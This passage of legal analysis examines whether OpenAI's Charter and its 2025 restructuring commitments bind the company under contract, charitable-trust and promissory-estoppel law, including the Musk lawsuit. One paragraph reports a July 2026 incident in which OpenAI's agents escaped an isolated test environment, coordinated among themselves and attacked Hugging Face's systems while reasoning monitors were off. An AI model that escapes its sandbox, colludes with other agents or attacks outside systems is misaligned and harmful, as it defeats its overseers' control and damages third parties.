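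The parties to the memorandum are the Attorney General and the nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., for which a deputy general counsel of an OpenAI subsidiary signed. OpenAI PBC did not sign. When paragraph 4 provides that the PBC will do something, the nonprofit is therefore promising how a company it controls will behave. If the PBC refused, California's claim would be against the nonprofit, which could replace the PBC's directors. This arrangement is workable, but it depends on the nonprofit's willingness to use its power over a board with nearly the same members as its own. Paragraph 23 limits the terms to the parties, which counts against outsiders who hope to use the agreement. Whether a member of the public could sue on the Charter itself is a separate question of contract law.

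### Delaware's Statement of No Objection

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, instead issued a Statement of No Objection. In his 80,000 Hours interview, Whitmer contrasted California's memorandum, which both parties signed, with Delaware's statement, which is contingent on what OpenAI does. The result isn't a contract just because Delaware's governor called it an "agreement" and the headline of the Delaware Office of the Governor's *Governor Meyer Issues Statement on Delaware Department of Justice Settlement with OpenAI* (2025) called it a settlement. Delaware could try to prove a contract from the exchange itself, because OpenAI made commitments and received the state's non-objection in return.

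The Delaware Department of Justice described the commitment on the Charter in firmer terms than California did. According to its announcement, keeping the PBC's mission identical to the nonprofit's "will include the PBC using the principles" in the Charter. The announcement does not mention publishing them. If this were the operative text, the case for a duty to follow the Charter would be noticeably stronger in Delaware. But the announcement is a press release summarizing Delaware's statement. Not For Private Gain lists both paragraph 3 of that statement and California's paragraph 4 as a commitment to publish, so the press office may have paraphrased.

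The two states' terms are otherwise close. In the campaign's comparison, almost all of California's commitments, including mission-only decisions on safety and the committee's power to halt releases, have a matching paragraph in the Delaware statement. Under the Delaware announcement, the state will also get advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance", which is broader than California's list. That phrase might cover repealing the Charter, although OpenAI could argue that a statement of principles isn't part of its governance.

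Delaware needs a contract less than California does, because its attorney general already represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries under state law. If OpenAI broke a commitment, Attorney General Jennings could treat the breach as evidence that the directors were neglecting their charitable purpose and argue that her decision not to object no longer stood. Obsolete reported that both attorneys general made their non-objection depend on the conditions and reserved the right to go to court. Jennings told the *Financial Times* that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom" on the public's behalf.

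### Whether a board can bind its successors

A contract binds the corporation, so it normally remains in force after the directors who approved it leave. A new board inherits the old board's leases and loans even if it objects to them. Difficulties arise when a contract controls decisions that section 141(a) of Delaware's General Corporation Law gives to the board.

The leading dispute concerned Moelis & Company, an investment bank. Shortly before going public in 2014, the bank signed an agreement with its founder, Ken Moelis, that required the board to get his written approval for 18 categories of decision, covering much of what a board does. A pension fund that owned shares sued in 2023. In *West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund v. Moelis & Company* (2024), the Delaware Court of Chancery held that the approval rights were invalid. The court distinguished ordinary commercial contracts,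 which may restrict a company for a business purpose, from internal governance arrangements, which decide who runs it. It held that an arrangement taking so much power from the board belongs in the certificate of incorporation.

Delaware's legislature responded within months by adding Section 122(18), in force since August 2024. It lets a corporation agree with its current or prospective stockholders to restrict its own actions, to seek someone's approval before acting, or to do or not do something. The contract still can't contain anything that would be unlawful in the certificate. In January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the *Moelis* decision because the pension fund had sued too late. The court did not decide whether the founder's approval rights would have survived a prompt challenge, but that question matters much less for new agreements with stockholders because the statute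 now covers them.

OpenAI's safety committee benefits from this change. Its approval right comes from a contract between the PBC and the Foundation, one of the PBC's stockholders, so section 122(18) appears to cover it. The rule that PBC directors consider only the mission on safety questions is even more secure, because OpenAI put it in the PBC's certificate, as section 141(a) allows. The memorandum describes this rule as consistent with section 141(a), which suggests that its drafters had the problem in mind.

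The California MOU doesn't fit section 122(18), because the Attorney General isn't a stockholder, but it probably doesn't need to. An agreement that settles a regulator's concerns about a charity is more like an external contract than a founder's attempt to keep control, and this one gives California no veto over the boards' ordinary decisions. Some terms do affect governance, such as those on the number of independent directors, but the Foundation keeps major choices, including whether its board gives up its special voting shares.

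Delaware law also limits promises about how directors will decide. In *Paramount Communications v. QVC Network* (1994), the Delaware Supreme Court said that a contract is unenforceable to the extent that it requires a board to act in a way that limits the exercise of its fiduciary duties. If paragraph 4 did oblige the PBC to step aside for a careful rival, and the Foundation's directors honestly concluded that stepping aside would be a disaster for humanity, they would say that their duty to the mission prevented them from making the PBC comply. A court could avoid this conflict by reading "will use" as something less than an absolute promise, and judges often prefer readings that avoid such conflicts.

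The Attorney General could reasonably answer by citing *UniSuper*, where News Corporation used the same principle to challenge its own promise of a shareholder vote. The court rejected the argument because directors' duties exist for the shareholders' benefit, and the promise gave shareholders more say. An agreement with the Attorney General, who protects a charity's beneficiaries, is broadly similar. But News Corporation's promise was simple and let the people it protected make a decision. The stop-and-assist clause would commit OpenAI to one particular decision, whatever the Attorney General thought best at the time.

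### Compliance so far

The campaign Not For Private Gain checked OpenAI's compliance with the two states' terms in September 2026. Of the 20 commitments, it rated 5 as compliant and 8 as presumed compliant, which generally meant it had found no public sign of a breach. It rated 3 as potentially noncompliant and the other 4 as partial, uncertain or not yet due. The campaign opposed the restructuring and relied on public information, so its ratings are no substitute for a finding by a court or an attorney general.

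The safety committee is the clearest success. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that the committee had twice formally requested a delay of a model and had caused other delays by asking for more information. He said the company had not pushed back. His testimony shows that the power to delay releases works in practice, although OpenAI has not said which models were involved or why. Neither the contract that gives the committee its approval right nor OpenAI's interpretation of "safety and security" is public.

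The most serious doubts concern the rule on mission-only decisions. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Roughly 1,200 of OpenAI's agents had found a way to communicate, and about 700 took part in the attack. On June 27, staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required". After the agents crashed an internal server on July 4, OpenAI patched it and resumed its cybersecurity tests three days later. OpenAI's monitors for checking its models' reasoning were not running on those tests.

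*Not For Private Gain* says these events call into question whether the PBC is following paragraph 8. They show poor safety decisions, but paragraph 8 governs what directors may consider, not how well the company performs. To prove a breach, an attorney general would need evidence that the PBC's directors dealt with the matter and gave weight to something other than the mission, such as the cost of a delay. If the directors never heard about the warnings, the better claim would be that they failed to supervise. It is not publicly known whether the safety committee learned of the earlier problems before the attack. OpenAI has said the committee is overseeing its investigation.

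The campaign also found no sign that the Foundation had staff dedicated to overseeing the PBC, although the PBC must supply the resources that the nonprofit reasonably needs. It questioned the independence of several directors who run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. The memorandum lets the PBC's own board judge whether an outside interest compromises a director, which makes that term hard to enforce.

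Paragraph 17 requires the PBC to publish a report at least once a year demonstrating its progress toward the mission. None had appeared by early September 2026; the first anniversary of the restructuring was October 28. Not For Private Gain called for the first report to cover the stop-and-assist commitment, how the safety committee had used its powers, and whether those powers would survive a sale of shares to the public. The memorandum does not require the PBC to address any of these topics. If a report did discuss the commitment, it would give the attorneys general OpenAI's own interpretation of "the principles the PBC will use", which they could quote in a later dispute over paragraph 4.

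## When gifts made for a stated mission create a charitable trust

The California MOU binds OpenAI because the nonprofit signed it. A charity can also take on an obligation by accepting money. If a donor gives for a particular charitable purpose, the charity may hold the gift in charitable trust, meaning it must use the property only for that purpose. A pledge that persuaded people to give could then supply the terms of the trust, even if the charity never put it in its certificate of incorporation. Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's largest early donors, brought the main test of this theory. He lost in May 2026 because he sued too late, and the court never decided whether his gifts had created a trust.

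### The elements of a charitable trust

A charitable trust needs property, a charitable purpose, and a settlor (the person whose gift creates the trust) who shows an intention to create it. In her *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the federal judge in Musk's case, took this list from a 1999 California decision.

A charitable trust requires property, so many people who helped a lab because they believed in its mission could not have created one. Musk said that he had given OpenAI his time, expertise and reputation as well as money. Citing a 1951 California Supreme Court decision, OpenAI answered that nobody can hold knowledge, skill or labor in trust. On that reasoning, a researcher who took a job at OpenAI because of its Charter could not create a trust that way, because work is not property.

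AI research for the public's benefit easily counts as a charitable purpose. The *Restatement (Third) of Trusts*, a summary of trust law that American courts often follow, defines charitable purposes to include the advancement of knowledge and anything else that benefits the community. It is harder to determine whether the donor gave for a specific purpose. Under the *Restatement*, an outright gift to a charity for its general purposes is charitable but doesn't create a trust, while a gift for a specific purpose, such as supporting medical research, does.

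A charity can't spend a gift however it likes, even if the gift was made without specific restrictions. In *Pacific Home v. Los Angeles County* (1953), the California Supreme Court held that all the assets of a purely charitable corporation are subject to a charitable trust for the purposes in its articles of incorporation. Lawyers therefore use "charitable trust" for both the duty created by the articles and the extra duty that comes with a particular gift.

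| | Gift for general purposes | Gift for a specific purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Example | Money for a hospital | Money for a hospital's research on one disease |
| Source of the limits | The certificate and bylaws | The terms of the gift, in addition to the certificate and bylaws |
| What the limits cover | All the charity's assets | The property given, and perhaps what the charity bought with it |
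| Who can enforce them | The attorney general and some insiders, such as directors | The same people and, at least on Gonzalez Rogers's reading of California law, the donor |

An outside text adds little to the restrictions on a general gift, because the certificate already limits how the money can be used. It could matter much more for a specific gift if the donor and the charity both treated the text as describing what the money was for.

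### How an appeal to donors can supply the terms

Most donors respond to an appeal that the charity wrote rather than setting their own terms. Under section 17510.8 of California's Business and Professions Code, a charity that accepts contributions must use them for the charitable purposes it declared when it sought them. This duty begins when the charity accepts the money, so it doesn't depend on a signed gift agreement.

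Quoting a published pledge in a fundraising appeal is probably the easiest way for it to become binding under trust law. Suppose a lab's fundraising page quoted a promise to step aside for a careful rival, and people gave in response. California's Attorney General could argue that the promise was part of the lab's declared purpose. The lab would reply that it had asked for money to do research, and that the promise concerned how it would act in a race, not how it would use donations. That argument would be weaker if the lab had told donors that their money would never pay for such a race.

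Section 17510.8 is less useful to donors themselves. In the motion that led to the 2026 order, OpenAI (2025) pointed out that the section says it declares existing trust law and does not mention a donor's right to sue. Federal courts in California had held in 2004 and 2016 that only the Attorney General, or someone he authorizes, can enforce the duties it creates. OpenAI also argued that the section covers appeals to the public but not to a charity's own members. Musk was a member of OpenAI until he left its board in February 2018, and OpenAI said it had not asked him for money after that. The judge allowed Musk's trust claim on other grounds, so she did not have to decide the section's scope.

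The dates would also have made it hard to read the Charter into Musk's gifts. OpenAI published it in April 2018, after his large quarterly donations had stopped. He kept paying for office space until September 2020, but those later payments came to less than $10 million. He could not have given the rest because of the Charter, so his case depended mainly on what the founders had told one another before it existed.

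### Musk's gifts and the founders' assurances

Musk gave about $38 million between 2016 and 2020, more than a quarter of the $133.2 million in contributions that OpenAI reported for those years. Earlier accounts of the lawsuit put his gifts at $44 million or $45 million. He gave $5 million each quarter in 2016 and 2017, and a total of $12.7 million for OpenAI's offices.

By 2017 the founders had concluded that building AGI would take more money than donors would give. Altman, Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, appeared to favor a for-profit affiliate, while Musk suggested attaching OpenAI to his company Tesla. In September Musk wrote that he would stop funding OpenAI until the others firmly committed to staying, because otherwise he was "essentially providing free funding for you to create a startup". Altman replied the next day that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit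 structure. Brockman sent a similar assurance through Shivon Zilis, an OpenAI director who worked for Musk.

Brockman's private notes from that November, which Musk's lawyers obtained during the lawsuit, gave a different impression. He wrote that he couldn't say they were committed to the nonprofit: "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". (A B corp is a for-profit company with a social mission.) He also wrote that converting OpenAI without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt".

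Altman sent Musk the terms of the planned for-profit subsidiary in August 2018 and a draft announcement in March 2019. Musk did not respond to either, but after the news came out he asked Altman to make clear that Musk had no financial interest in the subsidiary. OpenAI then moved all its employees and nearly all its intellectual property from the nonprofit to the subsidiary. The judge found no evidence that Altman had told Musk about the transfer. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 and $2 billion in 2021, and promised $10 billion in 2023.

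Musk first sued in a California state court in February 2024 and withdrew the case that June, a day before a hearing on whether to dismiss it. He sued again in federal court on August 5, 2024, and later added Microsoft as a defendant. He eventually brought 26 claims. The main ones turned out as follows:

| Claim | May 2025 | January 2026 | Trial, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of charitable trust | Allowed | Allowed | Too late |
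| Unjust enrichment | Allowed | Allowed against OpenAI, not Microsoft | Too late |
| Express contract | Dismissed | | |
| Implied contract | Allowed | Musk had already dropped it | |
| Fraud and constructive fraud | Allowed | Allowed | Not among the claims the jury considered |
| False advertising under California law | Dismissed | | |
| Breach of duties owed to OpenAI itself | Dismissed | | |
| Microsoft's assistance with a breach of fiduciary duty | Allowed | Allowed | Too late |

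### The "toss-up" of March 2025

Musk asked the court for a preliminary injunction to stop OpenAI from turning into a for-profit company while the case went on. To get one, he had to show that he was likely to win. Judge Gonzalez Rogers refused in March 2025 because whether a charitable trust had been created "remains a toss-up" (quoted in Law360, *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*).

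The evidence was mostly emails. According to Courthouse News, the judge noted that Musk had no contract or gift document setting out terms, but she rejected OpenAI's argument that there was "no evidence" of specific commitments. Evidence that Musk had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit company himself also made it harder to argue that staying a nonprofit had been a condition of his gifts.

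She was more sympathetic on the question of harm. Local News Matters quoted her as agreeing that "significant and irreparable harm" follows when the public's money pays for a nonprofit's conversion into a for-profit. She also offered an early trial on the trust claim, and some commentators took this as a sign of how she would rule. *A different take on the Musk v OpenAI preliminary injunction* quotes the podcast host Rob Wiblin as saying that she "seemed very sympathetic to Musk". But she had found only that the harm would be serious if the conversion was unlawful, and whether it was unlawful depended on the question she had called a toss-up.

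### Which claims survived in May 2025

Two months later, the judge decided which claims could continue, assuming Musk's allegations were true. Gonzalez Rogers (2025), in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss*, dismissed the claim that OpenAI had broken an express contract. Both sides agreed that no single document contained one, and she held that emails exchanged between 2015 and 2019 did not form one either. She let Musk argue that the parties' conduct had created an implied contract. He dropped that claim in October 2025, when he had to choose between it and unjust enrichment, a claim for the return of a benefit that would be unfair to keep.

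Her ruling on false advertising is the most relevant to published pledges. Musk's claim relied on OpenAI's founding announcement of December 2015. By his own account, he had agreed to fund the project that June, and his own exhibits showed that he had helped write the announcement. A person can hardly claim that a statement misled him into giving if he helped write it and had already decided to give. An ordinary donor who read a lab's website and then sent money would not have this problem.

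The judge also dismissed the claims that Altman and Brockman had breached their duties to OpenAI. Musk and Zilis had brought these claims derivatively, meaning on OpenAI's behalf, but no longer had standing. Musk had held no position at OpenAI for years. The court in *Oberly* let former directors sue, but OpenAI cited a 2023 California Supreme Court decision as holding that they may not. California's Attorney General had also refused Musk permission to sue in the state's name. Musk could therefore sue only over his own gifts, which made their terms central to the case.

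### Whether a donor can sue

OpenAI asked the judge to end the case before trial. She refused on January 15, 2026, and explained why Musk could enforce a trust if one existed.

In *Holt*, the osteopathic college case, the California Supreme Court reasoned that people with a "special interest" in a charity may supplement the Attorney General's work, and remarked in passing that donors who direct their contributions to certain purposes also have an interest. In *L.B. Research & Education Foundation v. UCLA Foundation* (2005), a California appeals court let a donor sue after the university allegedly failed to meet the conditions of a gift for a professorship in heart and chest surgery. The third *Restatement* later added settlors, the people who create trusts, to those who may enforce a charitable trust. Gonzalez Rogers read these authorities together to mean that a donor who creates a trust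 can sue to enforce it.

OpenAI had a serious argument that Musk could not sue as a settlor. The court in *Holt* relied on the second *Restatement*, which expressly excluded settlors from those who can sue, and OpenAI said that no California court had adopted the third *Restatement*'s change to that rule. A California appeals court wrote in *Patton v. Sherwood* (2007) that a settlor can't sue without a right to get the property back, which Musk admitted he did not have. OpenAI read *L.B. Research* as a case about a donor with such a right. The judge disagreed, because the money in that case would have gone to another University of California medical school rather than back to the donor.

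The federal trial judge was probably right about *L.B. Research*, but her view does not bind California's courts, and *Patton* gives the next charity a good reason to contest it. The outcome would very likely be different in Delaware, where, under *Wier*, only the attorney general can enforce charitable trusts.

OpenAI, which is incorporated in Delaware, argued that section 5142 of California's Corporations Code, which lets certain people sue over a breach of charitable trust, covers only California corporations. The law of the state where a corporation is incorporated normally governs its internal affairs, but the judge applied the section anyway because OpenAI had gathered its charitable assets in California, ran its business there and had allegedly breached its duties there. OpenAI said that no court had applied the section to an out-of-state corporation before. If the judge's view prevails,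 a lab with its offices in San Francisco can't avoid California's rules about donors by incorporating in Delaware.

### Gifts that passed through other organizations

Musk donated to OpenAI through intermediaries. Until OpenAI had its tax exemption, he gave to YC.org, a charity that collected donations for OpenAI. He then used donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity. Donors to such a fund get an immediate tax deduction and can recommend where the money goes, but the fund owns the money and has no legal obligation to follow their advice.

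OpenAI argued that Musk had therefore given up any legal interest in the money before OpenAI received it, and that if the gifts created a trust at all, its settlors were Vanguard, Fidelity and YC.org. OpenAI relied on *Pinkert v. Schwab Charitable Fund* (2022), in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that a donor could not sue a donor-advised fund over its fees.

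The judge distinguished Musk's case from Pinkert's. Pinkert had sued the fund over its fees, on which he had no right to advise, while Musk was suing the charity that received the money. Musk had used his right to recommend a recipient, and nobody could point to a time when the funds or YC.org had not followed his instructions. Pinkert had also attached no conditions to his gift. The judge added that ruling otherwise would leave many charitable trusts without anyone to enforce them, since wealthy donors often give this way.

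That concern is reasonable, but it doesn't fully answer OpenAI's point about the settlor. Donors can't easily impose binding conditions on money they already gave unconditionally to someone else. The judge recorded OpenAI's observation at the hearing that Musk's contributions to the funds were unconditional and irrevocable. OpenAI said that no court had ever let a donor to such a fund sue the final recipient for breach of trust.

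### A specific gift that matches the mission

OpenAI's main argument on the merits was that Musk had donated for its general purposes. Its tax returns and audited accounts listed no restricted donations, and Musk had access to them and did not object. OpenAI said the terms he claimed were the same commitments it had made to everyone in its certificate, Charter and other public documents. Every gift to a charity is subject to the charity's stated mission. If that were enough to create a specific trust, every donor could sue whenever a charity changed direction.

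Musk replied that he had given his money on two terms, that OpenAI be open source and that it remain a nonprofit. The judge held that there was enough evidence to try the question of whether he had set those terms. She also held that a term can count even if it doesn't go beyond the charity's mission. Her example was a gift to a research hospital "to support medical research", which creates a trust under the *Restatement* even though the hospital exists partly to do such research. Musk's alleged condition that OpenAI stay as it was could be specific in the same way.

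Her reasoning makes sense if one separates the content of a term from how it becomes part of a gift. A donor can insist on something the charity already intends to do, perhaps fearing that it will change its mind, but the donor still has to insist on it. Reading the Charter, liking it and giving money doesn't by itself turn each of the Charter's sentences into a condition. OpenAI's worry about lawsuits from every donor is therefore a good reason to require proof that the donor set terms, but it doesn't justify ignoring terms that match the mission.

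Musk's evidence on this point was mixed. His September 2017 email made further funding conditional on a commitment to stay a nonprofit, but by then he had already given most of his large quarterly donations. For the earlier gifts, he had to rely on the founders' discussions and the original certificate, whose wording on open source was weaker than the term he claimed.

An attorney general could use a statement in OpenAI's motion against it. OpenAI wrote that all charitable donations "are made subject to public undertakings like these", just after a list that includes the Charter. Read literally, this means everyone who gave to OpenAI after April 2018 gave subject to the Charter. OpenAI would answer that it was describing broad missions and goals, and the decisions it cited refer to certificates and bylaws rather than web pages. Still, it would have some difficulty arguing in court later that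 the Charter has no bearing on how it may use donated money.

### The trial and the verdict

The trial began in Oakland in late April 2026. The judge had split it into liability and remedies phases. The nine jurors served only as advisers, so she could reject their answers. According to Piedmont Exedra's *In the hands of humans*, the jurors heard 11 days of testimony from more than 20 witnesses.

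The judge's jury instructions gave money for a hospital's research "on a particular disease" as an example of a specific gift. Her January order had used a broader example, treating medical research in general as specific enough. Musk said he had given for the safe, open-source development of AI, for humanity's benefit and not for anyone's enrichment. That purpose is closer to medical research in general than to research on one disease, so the new example probably helped OpenAI, although the judge did not tell the jury that a broader purpose must fail.

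Musk's lawyers argued that OpenAI had broken the trust in 2023, when it gave Microsoft valuable rights to its technology and a larger share of its profits. They also pointed to insiders' shares, including Brockman's $30 billion stake. Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over and sold the Picassos. OpenAI's lawyers replied that the nonprofit now had about $200 billion to pursue its mission. As Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reported, the defendants also argued that OpenAI had spent Musk's donations years before the deadline for suing over them.

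The jury had to consider that deadline first. Musk had three years to sue OpenAI for breach of trust and two for unjust enrichment, counted from when he knew, or should have known, that he had a claim. Because he sued on August 5, 2024, his trust claim was too late if he could have brought it before August 5, 2021. The cutoff was August 5, 2022 for unjust enrichment and November 14, 2021 for the claim against Microsoft.

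Both sides had awkward positions on timing. OpenAI denied doing anything wrong, but it also had to argue that Musk should have noticed the alleged wrong years earlier, and it pointed to the subsidiary it had announced in 2019. Microsoft's lawyer repeatedly cited a September 2020 post in which Musk wrote that Microsoft had essentially captured OpenAI. Musk had to explain why Microsoft's 2023 investment, which Molo called "a horse of a different color", had alarmed him when the investments in 2019 and 2021 had not.

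On May 18, after less than two hours, the jurors decided unanimously that all the claims were filed too late. The verdict interrupted the first witness of the remedies phase, an expert who had traced $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations (Daily Journal, *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*, 2026). Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict and dismissed the claims. She said a substantial amount of evidence supported the verdict (The Decoder, 2026).

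Musk called the result a "calendar technicality". OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, said it was substantive, because Musk had held back his claims to use them against a competitor. Musk's description is closer to what the jury decided, because the jurors found that he knew or should have known enough to sue and were not asked why he had waited. But the deadline serves a purpose, because in the years before Musk sued, investors put billions of dollars into OpenAI and employees earned shares in it, which would have made a late order to undo the structure much more disruptive.

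The verdict is a warning to donors when a lab drifts gradually from its mission. The lab can argue that nothing serious has happened yet if they sue early, or that they waited too long if they sue later. Attorneys general have more time. California's Government Code, for example, gives the state's Attorney General ten years to sue to enforce a charitable trust.

### What the court left undecided

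Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit. On May 26, *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims* (Swift, 2026) reported that his lawyers were preparing for the appeal and for a possible second phase in the trial court, which would cover antitrust claims and OpenAI's counterclaims against Musk. In federal court, a losing party normally cannot appeal until the judge has resolved every claim, unless the judge enters final judgment on some of them earlier.

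An appeal might also fail to settle whether Musk's gifts created a charitable trust. The Ninth Circuit would not need to decide that if it agrees that he sued too late. It would first have to find that he had standing under the Constitution, so it might rule on whether gifts made through donor-advised funds can support standing. It would probably consider the terms of the gifts only if it revived the claim or if OpenAI persuaded it to uphold the result based on those terms.

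So no court has decided whether OpenAI held Musk's donations in trust or whether the 2023 deal with Microsoft broke the terms of any such trust. Nor has any court decided whether the Charter binds OpenAI or its directors. Musk's lawyers cited the Charter as one source of his conditions, but the two conditions he pressed were openness and nonprofit status. The Charter doesn't promise that OpenAI will remain a nonprofit, and it says OpenAI expects to publish less in the future. Even a complete victory for Musk would have settled little about the stop-and-assist clause.

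A donor who wanted that clause to bind a lab could avoid most of Musk's difficulties by putting the terms in writing before giving. The gift agreement could cite a dated version of the Charter, make the money conditional on the lab following the clause, and send whatever is left to another charity if the lab breaks it, much as the donor did in *L.B. Research*. But a trust covers only the property in it, so the lab might have to stop using that donor's money to compete with a careful rival but could keep competing with its other funds.

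## Whether a public pledge can be enforced as a contract or promise

Unlike a charitable trust, a contract can govern everything a lab does, regardless of whose money it is spending. The other party can also sue without waiting for an attorney general. But a contract requires an identifiable other party, something given in exchange, and terms definite enough for a judge to enforce. Promissory estoppel requires reasonable reliance on a clear promise instead of an exchange.

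### Who received the promise and what they gave for it

A company can make a binding offer to the whole world. In *Carlill v. Carbolic Smoke Ball Company* (1893), an English case still read by American law students, a company advertised £100 to anyone who caught influenza after using its smoke ball as directed. It said it had deposited £1,000 with a bank to show its sincerity. Louisa Carlill caught influenza after using the ball, and she won her £100 because she had done what the advertisement required.

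OpenAI's Charter requires nothing of its readers, so it is hard to say who could accept it as an offer, or how. Encode (2024), an advocacy group, told the federal court in Elon Musk's case that OpenAI and its board had made "binding commitments to the public". Encode based this on OpenAI's status as a public charity, which creates duties under charity law, not a contract. A rival lab would be a more natural party to a contract, because it would receive OpenAI's help, but it has promised OpenAI nothing in return.

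A contract requires consideration, meaning something given in exchange for the promise, so an employee who joined OpenAI in 2017 can't say that joining was consideration for a Charter published in 2018. Work done after the Charter was published might count. In *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000), a telephone company had published a policy of finding new positions for managers whose jobs it eliminated. The California Supreme Court treated the policy as an offer that managers accepted by continuing to work. But it also held that the company could end a policy of indefinite duration after a reasonable time, if it gave reasonable notice and didn't interfere with vested benefits. An OpenAI employee who persuaded a judge that the Charter was part of their employment contract could still lose its protection in the same way.

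### The bargain in *UniSuper*

The investors in *UniSuper v. News Corporation* sued over the company's broken policy on poison pills. They had a much stronger claim to a contract because the company needed their votes to move to Delaware. In late September 2004, the company refused to change its proposed certificate of incorporation. The investors' adviser publicized the failed talks, opposition grew, and by October 1 the company was negotiating again.

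The resulting package contained three amendments to the certificate, limits on how Rupert Murdoch could sell his voting shares, and the board's policy on poison pills. In return, the investors agreed to vote for the move. The Delaware Court of Chancery accepted that those votes could be consideration for the company's promise.

The company's wording also helped the investors. Its press release and letter to shareholders announced the policy and added that a poison pill could not continue on similar terms without shareholders' approval. The court thought this might show an agreement not to repeal the policy before shareholders voted. The chief executive of a News Corporation business took a narrower view in an August 2005 article, writing that the company had promised to establish a policy, had done so, and had never said it wouldn't change it.

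The investors had won only the first stage of the case. Chandler (2006), the judge, wrote in *UniSuper, et al. v. News Corporation, et al* that he viewed the alleged contract with "great skepticism" because they had supplied so little detail. He also left open whether he would grant them any relief if they proved it. According to Morris James' *Court of Chancery Orders Parties to Modify Release Language in Settlement Agreement* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court refused to hear News Corporation's appeal, a trial was due to begin in April 2006, and the parties then settled. No court therefore decided whether the policy was part of a contract.

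OpenAI had no shareholders to win over when it published the Charter, and their absence weakens a claim in a second way. News Corporation argued that under section 141(a) of Delaware's General Corporation Law, only the certificate could restrict the board's power. Chandler answered that the section prevents a board from ceding power to outsiders, whereas this contract gave power to the shareholders, from whom the board's own power derives. Delaware Litigation's *Shareholder v Director Powers* (2006) reports that two law bloggers, Gordon Smith and Steve Bainbridge, thought even that went too far. Employees, donors and rival labs are all outsiders to a nonprofit, so Chandler's reasoning would not help them.

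Chandler's second opinion is more helpful to them. He observed that boards routinely accept restrictions in contracts with third parties, such as merger agreements, and that directors' fiduciary duties, not section 141(a), limit these contracts. He described the shareholders' role as "an additional reason" to enforce the promise. On this view, a nonprofit could promise an outsider by contract that it would step aside, as long as the contract didn't force its directors to betray the mission.

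### Missing terms and agreements to agree

Chandler also doubted that News Corporation's promise was complete. He asked how long the policy was supposed to last, whether the board could ever modify it, and whether a future board could adopt a pill after shareholders had rejected one. The Charter leaves similar questions open. Its main obligation, the stop-and-assist clause, is also much harder to apply than a promise to hold a shareholder vote, because a judge would first have to decide what makes a project value-aligned and when it is close to AGI.

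OpenAI says in the clause it will work out the specifics in case-by-case agreements. A promise to settle essential terms later is called an agreement to agree, and courts normally refuse to enforce one because they would have to invent the missing terms. Courts are more willing to enforce a promise to negotiate in good faith, since a judge often doesn't need to decide what the deal should have been to tell whether someone refused to negotiate.

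In *SIGA Technologies v. PharmAthene* (2013), the drug developer SIGA had promised to negotiate a license with PharmAthene in line with an existing term sheet, then demanded far better terms once its drug looked valuable. The Delaware Supreme Court held that if the two companies would have reached a deal but for SIGA's bad faith, PharmAthene could recover the profits it had expected. In *Copeland v. Baskin Robbins* (2002), however, a California appeals court held that a party could recover only what it had lost by relying on the other side's broken promise to negotiate.

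A rival lab could argue that the Charter contains at least a promise to negotiate. The lab would have a reasonable case if OpenAI had told it directly that the two would hold talks under the clause, but a poor one if it had only read the Charter on OpenAI's website. Without a term sheet, the lab would also struggle to prove what agreement the talks would have produced.

The promise to stop competing might be enforceable without any further agreement. But a contract in which one leading lab agrees to stop competing with another could raise antitrust problems.

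### Promissory estoppel and the former employees

The Delaware Court of Chancery listed four things that a plaintiff relying on promissory estoppel has to show:

- the defendant made a promise;
- the defendant reasonably expected the promise to influence what the other person did;
- that person reasonably relied on it and acted to their detriment;
- only enforcement can avoid injustice.

In *UniSuper*, the estoppel claim survived because News Corporation's general counsel had allegedly made an oral promise to the president of the investors' adviser. The court did not extend the claim to the press release. Someone relying on the Charter would likewise have a stronger claim with evidence of a personal assurance, such as a recruiter's email promising that OpenAI would honor the stop-and-assist clause.

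The best public evidence that people relied on the Charter comes from twelve former employees who worked at OpenAI between 2018 and 2024. On April 11, 2025, the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig asked the court in Musk's case to accept a brief from them. They opposed OpenAI's plan at the time, under which the nonprofit would have given up control of the business. NBC San Diego's *Ex-OpenAI staffers support Musk's case* quotes the brief's argument that the plan would "breach the trust of employees, donors, and other stakeholders".

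The former employees wrote in their brief that OpenAI had used its structure to recruit people and had regularly assured staff that nonprofit control was "critical". Firstpost's *Ex-OpenAI staffers side with Elon Musk over firm's for-profit transition, file lawsuit* (2025) reported that Altman made this point at a staff meeting around the end of 2020. Some recruits turned down offers from competitors such as Google and Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them*. The former employees also argued that OpenAI could no longer credibly make the commitment in its stop-and-assist clause if its shareholders took control, because they would want it to race ahead.

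One of the twelve, the researcher Todor Markov, went further in a separate declaration, saying that OpenAI had used the Charter as "a smoke screen, something to attract and retain idealistic talent" (quoted in Goldman, 2025, *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit*). OpenAI didn't respond directly to his allegations about Altman, but said that the nonprofit would remain and the mission would stay the same.

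Gonzalez Rogers declined the former employees' brief on May 1, 2025, but did not find that they were wrong. She wrote in a footnote that the brief contained factual assertions and did not help her understand the legal issues. At that stage she was deciding whether Musk's own allegations were legally sufficient, so other people's testimony was of little use. She had earlier accepted a brief from Encode on a different question, whether to halt the restructuring. *Ex-OpenAI employee amici leave to file denied*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests the employees' brief may also not have mattered because what they relied on doesn't show what Musk relied on.

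### Four people who might have relied on the Charter

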